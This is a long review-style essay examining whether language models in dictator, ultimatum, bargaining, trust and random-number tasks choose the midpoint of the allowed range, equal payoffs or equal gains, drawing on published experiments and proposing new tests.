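The job-market experiment in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* includes a dictator game equivalent to dividing 100 points with gifts capped at 50. The dictator has 10 tokens. Keeping a token earns the dictator 10 points, while sending it earns each player 5, so sending x tokens leaves the dictator with 100 − 5x points and the recipient with 5x. The midpoint of the range is 5 tokens, but payoffs are equal only when the dictator sends all 10.

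All 116 participants chose how much to send before learning whether they would be the dictator. The largest group sent nothing. Roughly similar numbers sent each amount from one to six tokens, few sent seven to nine, and more sent 10. If many people had habitually chosen the midpoint, there would have been a peak at five tokens, but there was none. The rise at 10 is consistent with some people wanting equal payoffs, although 10 was also the largest gift allowed.

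The cap may still have influenced people. In standard dictator games hardly anyone gives more than half, so a cap at half removes options that few would have used. If only payoffs mattered, the usual large peak at an equal split should have remained, but the rise at 10 tokens was much smaller. Some people who would normally split evenly may have sent fewer tokens because 10 out of 10 felt like giving everything. However, the experiment had no comparison group with an uncapped range, and its unusual payoff table could also explain the smaller rise.

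### The one range experiment with language models

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, gave ten models two versions of a dictator game, structured like List's baseline and his $5 taking version. Both players start with S dollars and the dictator gets another S, where S is a random whole number from 10 to 100. The model can transfer any amount x from 0 to S in the Give version, and from −S to S in the Take version. The dictator ends with 2S − x and the recipient with S + x, so the equal-payoff point is S/2 in both versions. The midpoint of the allowed range is S/2 in the Give version and zero in the Take version.

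Each model played 10,000 times. In each trial the prompt randomly assigned a version of the game, a relationship to the recipient and a persona, with details such as age, occupation and personality type. The model had to state its transfer, its reason and both players' final payments. Ma discarded replies that got the payments wrong, which removed 4 percent of GPT-4o's replies but 95 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's.

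When the models could take as well as give, transfers fell significantly in seven of the ten models, and also in a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Ma added as a check. The option to take had no significant effect in the two Gemma 2 models or the smallest Phi-3 model.

The published tables of amounts pool the two versions but still allow a rough test. If half of the replies come from each version, a model that always equalizes payoffs would transfer 50 percent of S on average. A model that always chooses the midpoint would transfer half of S in one version and nothing in the other, for an average of 25 percent. The second column below shows each model's average transfer divided by its average S.

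| Model | Average transfer, % of average S | Lowest transfer, dollars | Replies kept, out of 10,000 | Did the taking option reduce transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 47 | −20 | 9,561 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32 | −23 | 8,997 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 0 | 9,633 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −85 | 4,020 | yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20 | 0 | 8,271 | not significantly |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 0 | 4,582 | not significantly |
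| Qwen2.5 72B | 40 | 0 | 5,442 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 0 | 535 | yes |
| Phi-3 14B | 38 | −10 | 2,980 | yes |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 50 | 0 | 773 | not significantly |

GPT-4o did not consistently choose the midpoint. Its average transfer was $26.05, close to the $27.68 needed for equal payoffs and almost twice the $13.84 expected from always choosing the midpoint. Ma kept nearly all of its replies, so about half of them must come from each version. Only a quarter of its transfers were below $13. Even if all of those came from the Take version, GPT-4o transferred $13 or more in about half of its Take trials, where the midpoint was zero. If it gave exactly half of S in the Give version, it gave about 44 percent in the Take version, a drop of six percentage points, whereas always choosing the midpoint would have produced a drop of 50.

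This helps to interpret GPT-4o's even splits in other games. They probably did not come from a pull towards the middle of the allowed range or from a fondness for the number 50, since S varied from trial to trial. The remaining explanations are equal payoffs, altruism and a rule of giving half of the extra money, which all predict S/2 here. Altruism and the rule of half are the stronger candidates, because GPT-4o's reaction to the multiplier in the experiment by He and colleagues counts against equal payoffs as its main aim.

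However, Ma's prompt may have made equal payoffs more likely. Ma asked the model for both players' final payments, which draws attention to how they compare, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4o might lean more towards the midpoint when it must reply with only a number, as it did in the multiplier experiment.

Gemma 2 27B shows how pooled averages can mislead. Its average transfer of 20 percent is close to the 25 percent expected from a model that always chooses the midpoint, but such a model would transfer very different amounts in the two versions, and Gemma's more than 8,000 replies showed no significant difference. It usually transferred nothing, whatever the range. Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same average, but its transfers changed when taking was allowed, so it could be following the midpoint in some of its replies. The results for the Qwen, Phi-3 and smallest Llama models are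 harder to use, because Ma discarded so many replies that most of the remaining ones may come from one version. The range is known for each reply, so publishing the transfers separately for the two versions would settle most of these questions without a new experiment.

The models also took money far less often than people did. Six of the ten never took a dollar in any reply that Ma kept. Discarded replies can't explain this for Llama 3.1 70B, since Ma discarded fewer than 4 percent of them. That model often transferred zero, which looks selfish in the Give version, but a selfish player would have taken everything in the Take version. Under nearly the same rules, the median dictator in List's experiment took 90 percent of the maximum. The models' reluctance to take could come from safety training or from the assigned personas, and Ma's experiment does not separate these.

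### Predicting people is a different task

A model can predict how people react to a changed range without reacting that way itself. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions of 108 dictator games run with people in 12 countries. Of these, 94 were standard games, eight had a taking option and six let the dictator give only all or nothing. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 each set of instructions and asked how 1,000 people in the country where the game was run would choose.

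GPT-4 predicted that a taking option would reduce giving. The predicted share of people who give something fell from 77.4 percent in the standard games to 55.5 percent in the games with a taking option, and the predicted share who give half fell from 23.6 to 8.5 percent. Both changes match the pattern in human experiments, but GPT-4 overestimated the amounts. In the games with a taking option, it predicted that people would give 17.6 percent on average, but they took 16.7 percent on average.

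These forecasts are not evidence about which point GPT-4 would choose. They may not even show that it reasoned about the range, because many of the experiments were online before its training data ended. Capraro and colleagues found the same results when they restricted the sample to papers available before 2021, but those are the papers that could have been in GPT-4's training data.

Ma also ran trials in which models predicted how much a human decision-maker with a given profile would transfer. Much the same factors influenced these predictions as influenced the models' own choices. But the instructions were to predict, while the final question was how much the decision-maker "should" transfer, so the answers may mix forecasts with advice.

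### Changing the words but not the range

Studies of giving and taking often change only the description of the game. In a take frame, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much of it to take. The possible final payoffs can be the same as in the standard game, which leaves the equal split halfway along the range. In their review of language-based preferences, Capraro and colleagues distinguish this change of description from adding an option to take. Ma calls the Give and Take versions "framings", but the Take version allows outcomes that the Give version does not, so they belong with the studies that add options.

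Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. In *The power of moral words*, the dictator could transfer either everything or nothing, and the instructions differed only in the verb. Only 5 percent chose the altruistic option when it was to "boost" the other player, compared with 29 percent when it was not to "steal". The options and payoffs were identical, so neither inequality aversion nor a habit of choosing the midpoint can explain the difference. When Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol gave GPT-4 the same instructions, it predicted 36.8 percent for "boost" and 55 percent for "steal". Its predictions differed in the same direction but greatly overestimated altruism in both cases.

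The experiment used an all-or-nothing game because it is very hard to write give and take versions that differ in only one word when a game has many possible amounts. Ma's Take version, for example, changes the lower limit from 0 to −S, but it also adds two sentences explaining that the model can transfer a negative amount and so take money from the other participant. Some of the drop in transfers could therefore be a reaction to the word "take". This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* reworded games without changing the payoffs or the allowed choices, and found that the pattern of a model's choices under one wording was often a poor guide to its choices under another.

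### The missing test

No published study appears to have changed only the range for a language model. Nobody seems to have set a minimum gift, capped gifts below the full pot or used a range such as 20 to 100. This also holds for newer models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, the range always runs from zero to the whole pot.

A small experiment would fill the gap. The model has 100 dollars, the recipient has nothing and each dollar given arrives as one dollar. One sentence in the prompt states that the model can give any whole number of dollars from one limit to another, and only those two numbers change. Four ranges are enough:

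| Rule | 0 to 100 | 0 to 84 | 16 to 100 | 16 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoff | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| Half of the largest allowed gift | 50 | 42 | 50 | 42 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The deliberately unusual limits put the midpoints at 42 and 58, which few models would have another reason to choose. With a cap of 80, the midpoint would be 40, which a model might choose because it is round or because people often offer 40 percent in ultimatum games. The floor of 16 also distinguishes choosing the midpoint from giving half of the largest allowed gift, which the cap alone can't do.

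If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 15 dollars, 200 replies for each range would be enough to detect a midpoint habit. The difference between two averages would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/200) = 1.5 dollars, and a midpoint habit would shift the average by 8 dollars, more than five times that. Repeating all four ranges in several wordings would show whether a shift depends on one phrasing. Models that can reason before answering should also be tested without reasoning, since a habit may appear only when they can't work out the payoffs.

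If a model gave 50 in all four ranges, an experimenter would still need a multiplier, or a recipient who already has some money, to tell whether the model was equalizing payoffs or giving half the pot.

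## Which split do models choose when players have outside options or unequal holdings?

Two players who split a pot in half end up equally rich only if they started with equal holdings, and they gain equally only if their outside options were equally good. Games with outside options or unequal holdings can therefore separate equal payoffs from equal gains. Language models have played two kinds of these games, price bargaining and the trust game. In both, their choices often differed from the equal-payoff point or the middle of the range, and sometimes from both.

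### An outside option creates a second range

Suppose two players have 100 dollars to divide. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 40 dollars and the responder gets nothing. The rules allow any offer from 0 to 100, but the proposer does better without a deal if the offer is above 60. The offers that both players can accept run from 0 to 60, and the middle of that range is 30.

An offer of 30 also splits the gain equally. The proposer ends with 70, which is 30 more than the outside option, and the responder gains 30 too. Equal payoffs still require an offer of 50, which would leave the proposer only 10 better off than with no deal.

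The middle of the acceptable offers is also the offer that gives both players equal gains, so changing the outside options cannot separate the two. If the proposer's outside option is d₁ and the responder's is d₂, acceptable offers run from d₂ to 100 − d₁. The middle of that range is (100 − d₁ + d₂) / 2, which gives each player the same gain over their outside option.

Bargaining theory also leads to an offer of 30. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. For an offer of x, the gains here are x and 60 − x, and their product is largest at an offer of 30, where it is 900, compared with 500 at an offer of 50. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) gives the first player's share as 1/2 + (d₁ − d₂) / 2, where d₁ and d₂ are the players' outside options as fractions of the pot. Outside options of 0.4 and 0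 therefore give the first player a share of 0.7. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two alternative solutions, which also lead to an offer of 30 here. One maximizes the smaller gain, and the other equalizes the gains as fractions of the most each player could get.

A minimum offer of 20 would pull all of these points apart:

| Rule | No outside option | Proposer's outside option is 40 | Same, with a minimum offer of 20 |
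|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Middle of the acceptable offers | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Midpoint of the allowed range | 50 | 50 | 60 |

### Fear of refusal can look like fairness

A selfish proposer can make the same offers as one who splits the gain equally. Suppose the proposer believes that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at an offer of 0 to 100% at an offer of 50. With no outside option, the offer that earns the most on average is 50. If the proposer has an outside option of 40, they lose less when an offer is refused, so the best offer drops to 30.

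A minimum offer of 20 doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the selfish proposer would still offer 30. An experimenter could remove it by telling the model that the responder will accept any allowed offer, because a selfish proposer would then offer the minimum.

The same problem affects attempts to measure inequality aversion with the standard ultimatum game. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, after checking that each could calculate both players' payoffs. They estimated a higher guilt weight for the models than for people, and a lower weight on having less than the other player. They treat the guilt weight as a tendency to offer more than necessary, but a proposer who expects low offers to be rejected would also offer more, so the guilt estimate may partly measure caution.

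### Where do agreed prices fall?

In most bargaining experiments with language models, a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. If an item costs the seller 40 dollars and is worth 60 to the buyer, any price between 40 and 60 benefits both, and at 50 each gains 10. The middle of the acceptable prices is always the equal-gain price, and if the players have no other money, it also gives them equal payoffs. A price in the middle can't show which of these a model was aiming at, but a price far from the middle is evidence that it wasn't aiming at any of them.

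*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) used these numbers, and most pairs of models agreed on prices below 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying $41 on average, which gave it $19 of the $20 gain. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models bargain between a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. Prices clustered at the edges of that range, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in four of six scenarios.

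A model can't aim for the middle if it doesn't know the other side's limit, so experiments that reveal both limits are more informative. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of copies of the same model bargain over a price, and instructed each copy to maximize its own gain. In the "coarse" condition, each side knew its own limit and whether a profitable deal existed. In the "full" condition, both knew the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v. The researchers scored a deal at price p as

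4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

The score is 1 when the gains are equal and 0 when one side gets everything or the two fail to agree. In negotiations of up to six messages, the average scores were:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

If the models were aiming for the middle, knowing where it was should have brought every score close to 1. GPT-6 Sol's score moved toward 1, but those of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 moved away from it. Grok 4.7's score of 0.17 would mean that one side got about 96 percent of the gain if every negotiation between copies of the model had ended in an equally lopsided deal. Failed negotiations also lower the score, but Erdogan and colleagues report that Grok's agreements themselves became less balanced.

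Selfish bargaining could explain Grok's result. The last message could only be an acceptance or a rejection, so the side that opened also made the final offer. A selfish opener could hold out until then and demand nearly everything.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, split the gains equally when it had exact information. Choosing the same price every time would not produce this result, because the costs and values varied. For example, the midpoint of the known range for both numbers, 20 to 100, is 60, but with a cost of 30 and a value of 50, the equal-gain price is 40. Claude may have been aiming for equal gains, or it may have chosen the middle of the acceptable prices as an obvious place to settle.

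Hard bargaining can also produce an even split. In theory, two equally patient and selfish players who can alternate offers indefinitely end up close to the Nash solution. That argument is weaker here because the negotiations had a fixed end.

In some experiments, the rules favor the middle. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had buyer and seller models name prices simultaneously and set the deal at the midpoint. If both had truthfully named their limits of 60 and 40, the price would have been 50 without either choosing it. *GLEE*, a benchmark by Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), defines the fairest price as the midpoint of the two valuations, so a high fairness score could reflect either a concern for fairness or a preference for the middle.

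*GLEE* has another game that could separate equal payoffs from an even split. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay can reduce one player's payoff more than the other's. If a round of delay leaves Alice with 90 percent of her share's value and Bob with 50 percent of his, an even split in the second round favors Alice. Equal payoffs would require giving her only about 36 percent of the sum. Shapira and colleagues calculate their fairness score from the shares before this reduction, so it doesn't test for equal payoffs.

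### Do models take outside options into account?

No published experiment appears to have given two language models a sum to divide and unequal cash outside options. The closest evidence shows that models sometimes ignore outside options and sometimes respond to them strongly.

*LLM Rationalis?* varied whether the buyer and seller had strong or weak alternatives to a deal. Sellers with weak alternatives still opened with very high prices, and buyers with strong ones still opened with very low prices. The models made larger concessions when their position was strong than when it was weak. An equal split of the gain would require smaller concessions from the stronger side, because a player with a better alternative should get a better price.

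*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found that models took account of their own outside options when voting on plans with numerical payoffs. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy requested a plan, another chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and a single "no" gave every group its outside option. Across 120 votes, the representatives approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. In the other 83, the representative whose group would have lost points always voted no.

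The model choosing the plan gave much less weight to the others' outside options. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so random choice would have selected one of them half the time. The model chose one in only 6 of 60 games, although it had seen all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. When Ali also displayed how many groups would gain under each plan, it chose one in 31 of 60. A model may therefore fail to offer an equal-gain split because it doesn't work out what the others would get without a deal. Experimenters should ask the model how much each player gains from an offer of 50 before interpreting that offer as a preference for equal payoffs.

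### The trust game separates three points

The trust game's rules already give the players unequal holdings. If the investor sends N of 100 dollars, the other player, the banker, can return anything from 0 to 3N, so the midpoint is 1.5N.

If the banker returns y, the investor ends with 100 − N + y and the banker with 3N − y. These are equal when

y = 2N − 50.

The midpoint and the equal-payoff point are the same only when the investor sends all 100 dollars. If the investor sends less than 25 dollars, the equal-payoff formula gives a negative number, so the banker can't equalize payoffs even by returning nothing.

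A banker might instead want both players to gain equally from the investment. The investor gains y − N and the banker gains 3N − y, so their gains are equal when the banker returns 2N, the investment plus half of the profit. *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness*, a study of people, uses this definition of fairness when it describes returning 100 points out of 150 as fair because each player then gains 50.

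As with outside options, the return that gives both players equal gains, 2N, is also the middle of a second range. Returns in that range, from N to 3N, leave both players at least as well off as they would be without the investment.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play both roles, with 30 separate sessions for each question. Their rules match the ones above. They list combined payoffs of $200 for an investment of $50, which is the $50 the investor kept plus the banker's $150, so the banker started with nothing. The returns, in dollars, were:

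| Investment | Midpoint | Equal payoffs | Equal gains | GPT-3.5, most common | GPT-3.5, average | GPT-4, most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | impossible | 20 | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 150 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 239.2 | 150 |

GPT-3.5 most often returned the equal-gain amount at all three investments, but it sometimes returned more, which raised its averages above that amount. It was not equalizing payoffs, since a return of $100 after a $50 investment leaves the investor with $150 and the banker with $50. It also did not usually choose the midpoint of the allowed returns.

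GPT-4 alternated between returning the equal-gain amount and returning half of the banker's money. At an investment of $50, it returned $89.17 on average (standard error $2.26). Seventeen replies of $100, the equal-gain amount, and 13 of $75, the midpoint, would produce these figures. If so, GPT-4 chose the midpoint in 43 percent of its replies and never chose equal payoffs. When Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice, it returned the equal-gain amount more often.

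At an investment of $100, GPT-4 usually returned half, which is both the midpoint and the equal-payoff amount. But equal payoffs can't explain its choices across the three investments. A banker trying to equalize payoffs would return nothing at $10, a third of the money at $50 and half at $100, whereas GPT-4's most common share fell from two-thirds to half as the investment grew. It seems to have switched between two simple rules, neither of which accounts for the money the investor had kept.

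The wording may have encouraged one of those rules. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) prints a version of the banker's prompt that describes the full amount as the initial investment plus a profit twice that size, which makes it easy to think of returning the investment and sharing the profit. The question about how much of the $150 to return also leaves out the $50 the investor still has, which a model must count to equalize payoffs. An experimenter could test this by stating both players' current holdings and removing the word "profit".

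People returned $59.21 on average after an investment of $50. That is closer to the equal-payoff amount than either model's average, but many people returned nothing, so the average doesn't show that people were aiming for equality.

### Have newer models played the banker?

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same games to newer models. With $50 invested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100, the equal-gain amount, rather than the midpoint of $75 or the equal-payoff amount of $50. The pattern was therefore not limited to the 2023 models.

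No study appears to have published a 2026 model's returns at several investment sizes. *BehaviorBench* and *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* both include the banker's question, at a single investment of $50. That is enough to separate the three points, but not to show whether a model follows the same rule at other investment sizes. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* covers only how much the investor sends. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) had people invest with an AI banker that chose its own returns, but it measured trust by the amount people sent.

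### Reciprocity complicates both roles

A banker may return money out of reciprocity, to reward the investor's trust. A banker who rewards larger investments more generously would return a larger share as N grows, but so would one who equalizes payoffs. The amount returned can still help distinguish the two motives, because equal payoffs require exactly 2N − 50. Reciprocity alone doesn't predict a particular amount, so it could also be the reason a model returns 2N.

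The investor's choice is even harder to interpret because it also depends on how much the investor expects to get back. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, most models invested about $50, the midpoint of the allowed range. A habit of choosing the midpoint could explain this, but so could caution about losing money. A selfish investor who didn't mind risk would normally send everything or nothing, depending on whether each dollar sent was expected to bring back more than a dollar.

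*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) pairs a trust game with a dictator game, using nearly identical prompts. In both, the model has $10 and the other player receives three times what it gives, but that player can return money only in the trust game. The difference in how much the model gives can show how much of its trust-game investment depends on expected returns.

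*Social Priors* (2026) adapted both games for models that its researchers had trained to be more prosocial or more antisocial. In the trust game, the models sent amounts that depended heavily on the other player's record. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 after ten exchanges with a player who had returned generous amounts, but nothing after three exchanges with one who had returned little. In the dictator version, the prosocial models gave more on average to someone using an AI assistant, but the antisocial models' gifts varied considerably between training runs.

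### Removing the investment

An experimenter can remove reciprocity from the banker's choice by assigning the same unequal holdings by chance. The model has 150 dollars, the other player has 50, and the model can transfer any amount from 0 to 150. Equal payoffs still require a transfer of 50, and the midpoint is still 75. But nobody has invested, so the model has no trust to reward or profit to share.

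If a model transfers 50 here but returns 100 as the banker, the investment makes it return more. If it gives 75 in both games, it is probably choosing the midpoint or giving away half of what it has. A transfer of 100 in both would suggest it gives away two-thirds of its money regardless of how the other player came to have less.

Unequal starting balances can show whether a model chooses the midpoint of the range or the equal payoff only if the two are different amounts. In Ma's version without taking, the recipient started with S dollars and the dictator with 2S. The dictator could give away at most S, so the midpoint was S/2, and giving S/2 also equalized the payoffs. If the dictator could have given away all 2S, the midpoint would have moved to S while the equal-payoff gift stayed at S/2.

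## Do models lean to the middle when no payoff is at stake, and does rewording remove it?

In every game so far, the number a model chose changed somebody's payoff. If models simply have a habit of choosing the midpoint, they should also choose it when the number affects nobody. In three recent studies of number choice, models mostly picked from the central part of the range, but they settled on the midpoint itself only in the smallest range.

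### Picking a number from 1 to N

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of small open models for a random integer between 1 and N. Ansari calculated the probability each model assigned to every possible answer, rather than collecting replies. Most families came in two versions: a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. The table gives the number that most often had the highest probability, both among 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format and among 16 base models.

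| Range | Midpoint | Tuned: commonest top pick | Tuned: how many of 33 | Base: commonest top pick | Base: how many of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 to 20 | 10.5 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 to 30 | 15.5 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 42 | 13 | 50 | 4 |

The result for 1 to 5 could reflect either a strong midpoint habit or a tendency to avoid endpoints and prefer odd numbers, because 3 is the only odd number in that range that isn't an endpoint. Tuned models almost never chose an endpoint in any range. The larger ranges separate these explanations better. From 1 to 10, the numbers nearest the midpoint are 5 and 6, but 7 was the top pick in 28 of the 33 cases.

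Ansari also tested the midpoint directly. Tuned models avoid round numbers, and the middle of a range is often round, so Ansari took the middle number that is not a multiple of 5 (for example, 51 in the range up to 100) and ranked its probability against the other numbers that are neither endpoints nor multiples of 5. If models strongly favored the midpoint, this number would rank near the top. For tuned models, its median rank was at the 67th percentile in the range up to 10, the 57th up to 20, the 55th up to 30 and the 41st up to 100. These models slightly favored the middle number in the smaller ranges and slightly avoided it in the largest.

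This test leaves out 50, the number that matters most in the dictator game. In the range up to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 roughly their proportional share of the probability, while tuned models gave them almost none. If instruction tuning makes models more likely to give away 50 dollars, it doesn't do so by making them favor the number 50 in general.

In an earlier study, *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found much the same in other models. The study covered 75,600 requests for a random number, made in seven languages to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models mostly chose 3 from 1 to 5 and 7 from 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, most leaned towards numbers above 50, and 37, 47 and 73 were among the favorites. Four of the six never chose a number below 20 or above 90. Llama 3.1 8B favored numbers from 42 to 47 and from 81 to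 87.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, examined the internal workings of Qwen3 models as they chose a number from 1 to 30. In one set of prompts, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79 percent, while Qwen3-8B gave 15 a probability of 53 percent and 17 a probability of 47 percent. The most likely number also depended on the wording. Huang and Liu reworded the request in twelve ways for Qwen3-4B, and the model completed a choice in nine of them, picking 15 five times, 17 once and some other number three times.

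Both 15 and 17 are close to the midpoint of 15.5, but a model that leans toward the midpoint should choose 16 as often as 15, since both are 0.5 away. In the probabilities Huang and Liu list for one prompt, 15 and 17 together account for more than 99.9 percent, so 16 gets less than 0.1 percent.

For that same prompt, Huang and Liu changed the activity of a single neuron, one of the model's small computing units, and the answer switched from 17 to 15. This doesn't show that one neuron controls the choice in general, because they had selected the only prompt where such a change had altered the top answer, and the two numbers were already nearly tied there. A second experiment, with a range of 1 to 40, gives stronger evidence of the neuron's role. Qwen3-4B answered 17 in only 2 percent of replies, but switching off the neuron raised this to 77 percent. The neuron may therefore help to adapt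 the answer to the stated range. Huang and Liu leave open where the preference for 17 comes from and whether their findings apply to other tasks.

### Why picking a number is different from dividing money

These results count against a tendency to choose the exact middle of any range, but they are weak evidence about gifts. Ansari and Coronado-Blázquez both asked for a *random* number, which favors answers that look arbitrary. Psychologists have suggested that people often pick 7 because it seems more spontaneous than an endpoint, an even number or the middle. A model imitating this would avoid 50 when asked for a random number, but not necessarily when dividing money.

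In a number-choice task, 17 and 71 are just labels, but in a dictator game they are amounts. Very low or very high amounts can seem stingy or reckless, which could push a model away from both ends. Splitting things in half is also a common convention, unlike picking the number halfway along a range. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), the Federal Reserve working paper, cites a 2023 study in which a model favored moderate options over extreme ones even when the extreme ones were better. A model could therefore favor moderate amounts without favoring middle numbers.

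Tuned models asked for a random number almost never choose an endpoint or a multiple of 10, but in dictator games models often give exactly 0 or exactly 50.

A closer test would keep the wording of the dictator game but add that both players will receive a fixed payment whatever number the model enters. A model with a midpoint habit should still answer 50. A model that chooses by payoff would have no reason to prefer any number, although it might still answer 50 because the text resembles a familiar game. Changing the range to 16 to 100 would show whether the answer moves to the new midpoint, 58.

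### A game in which half is also the selfish choice

Cook and colleagues provide better evidence against an unconditional habit, because their models chose amounts of money. They tested ten open models in a version of the dictator game where Player A offers Player B a proportion p of the pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A would offer nothing.

Eight of the models also played the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two shares and Player B chooses which one to take. A selfish Player B takes the larger share, so Player A gets the most by making the shares equal.

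In the pie game, a model would offer half whether it was selfish, wanted equal payoffs or chose the midpoint, so an even split doesn't show which motive it had. Because p runs from 0 to 1 in both games, a model that always chooses the midpoint should offer half in both, while a selfish model should offer half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game.

Cook and colleagues also described the dictator game from three perspectives. In the first-person version, the model divides the pot with the user. In the third-person version, it plays the part of Player A in a game between A and B. In the adviser version, it helps Player A to choose. Each model gave about 120 answers in each game, spread over these perspectives and several pot sizes. The researchers fitted a regression to the answers, which implies the following average offers, as a percentage of the pot, when the model did not have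 to explain its choice:

| Model | Pie game, first person | Dictator, adviser | Dictator, first person | Dictator, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 55.6 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 52.0 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 50.0 | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
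| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 49.9 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 53.7 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| Phi 4 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 50.1 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |

(These figures leave out the effect of pot size, which the researchers judged to be negligible.)

Gemma 3 behaved like a selfish player, offering half when that paid best and nothing otherwise. It showed no tendency to choose the midpoint or equalize payoffs in these games. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 stayed fairly close to half throughout, which either tendency could explain.

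For several other models, the offer depended on the perspective. Offers changed most in the adviser version, where Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout offered about 1 percent. But that prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, so the two models may simply have been following the instruction. They evidently did not stick to the midpoint whatever the goal.

The first-person and third-person versions are easier to compare because neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 15.9 percent in the first person and 43.7 percent in the third. The user is the recipient only in the first-person version, so a wish to please the user would have made the first-person offer the larger one. Llama 4 Maverick did offer more in the first person, 19.5 percent compared with 1.5 percent in the third.

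The midpoint and the equal-payoff point are the same in both versions, so an unconditional habit of choosing the midpoint can't explain the changes, and neither can a fixed preference over payoffs. The averages between 0 and half are probably mixtures, since Cook and colleagues report that offers from several models clustered near both values.

### Rewording the game

Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game as an ordinary transaction. In one version, the user has returned from Japan with yen that an acquaintance or a best friend wants to buy, and the model suggests a discount p. If the buyer refuses, the user loses nothing, because a currency exchange would buy the yen at full value. In another, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent by a proportion p, and again loses nothing if the tenant refuses.

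A discount of half still divides the value equally, and half is still the middle of the range. The regressions imply these averages, in percent, again without a request for reasons:

| Model | Dictator, third person | Currency exchange, two versions | Rent reduction, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 13.1 and 12.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | 38.5 and 15.3 | 21.6 and 5.9 |
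| Phi 4 | 44.9 | 53.1 and 37.0 | 16.0 and 6.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44.3 | 16.3 and 30.8 | 22.5 and 23.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 46.6 | 12.6 and 23.7 | 25.8 and 27.7 |

The currency exchange moved most of these models towards the selfish choice, and both Llama 4 models chose zero. In a third reworded version, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer. The Llama 4 models again chose zero, and OLMo 2's discount fell to less than a tenth. Phi 4's answer barely changed in the first currency version, where it suggested a discount of 53.1 percent, so the user would sell 100 dollars' worth of yen for about 47 dollars. But Phi 4 suggested much less than half for the rent, so its even splits also depended on the scenario.

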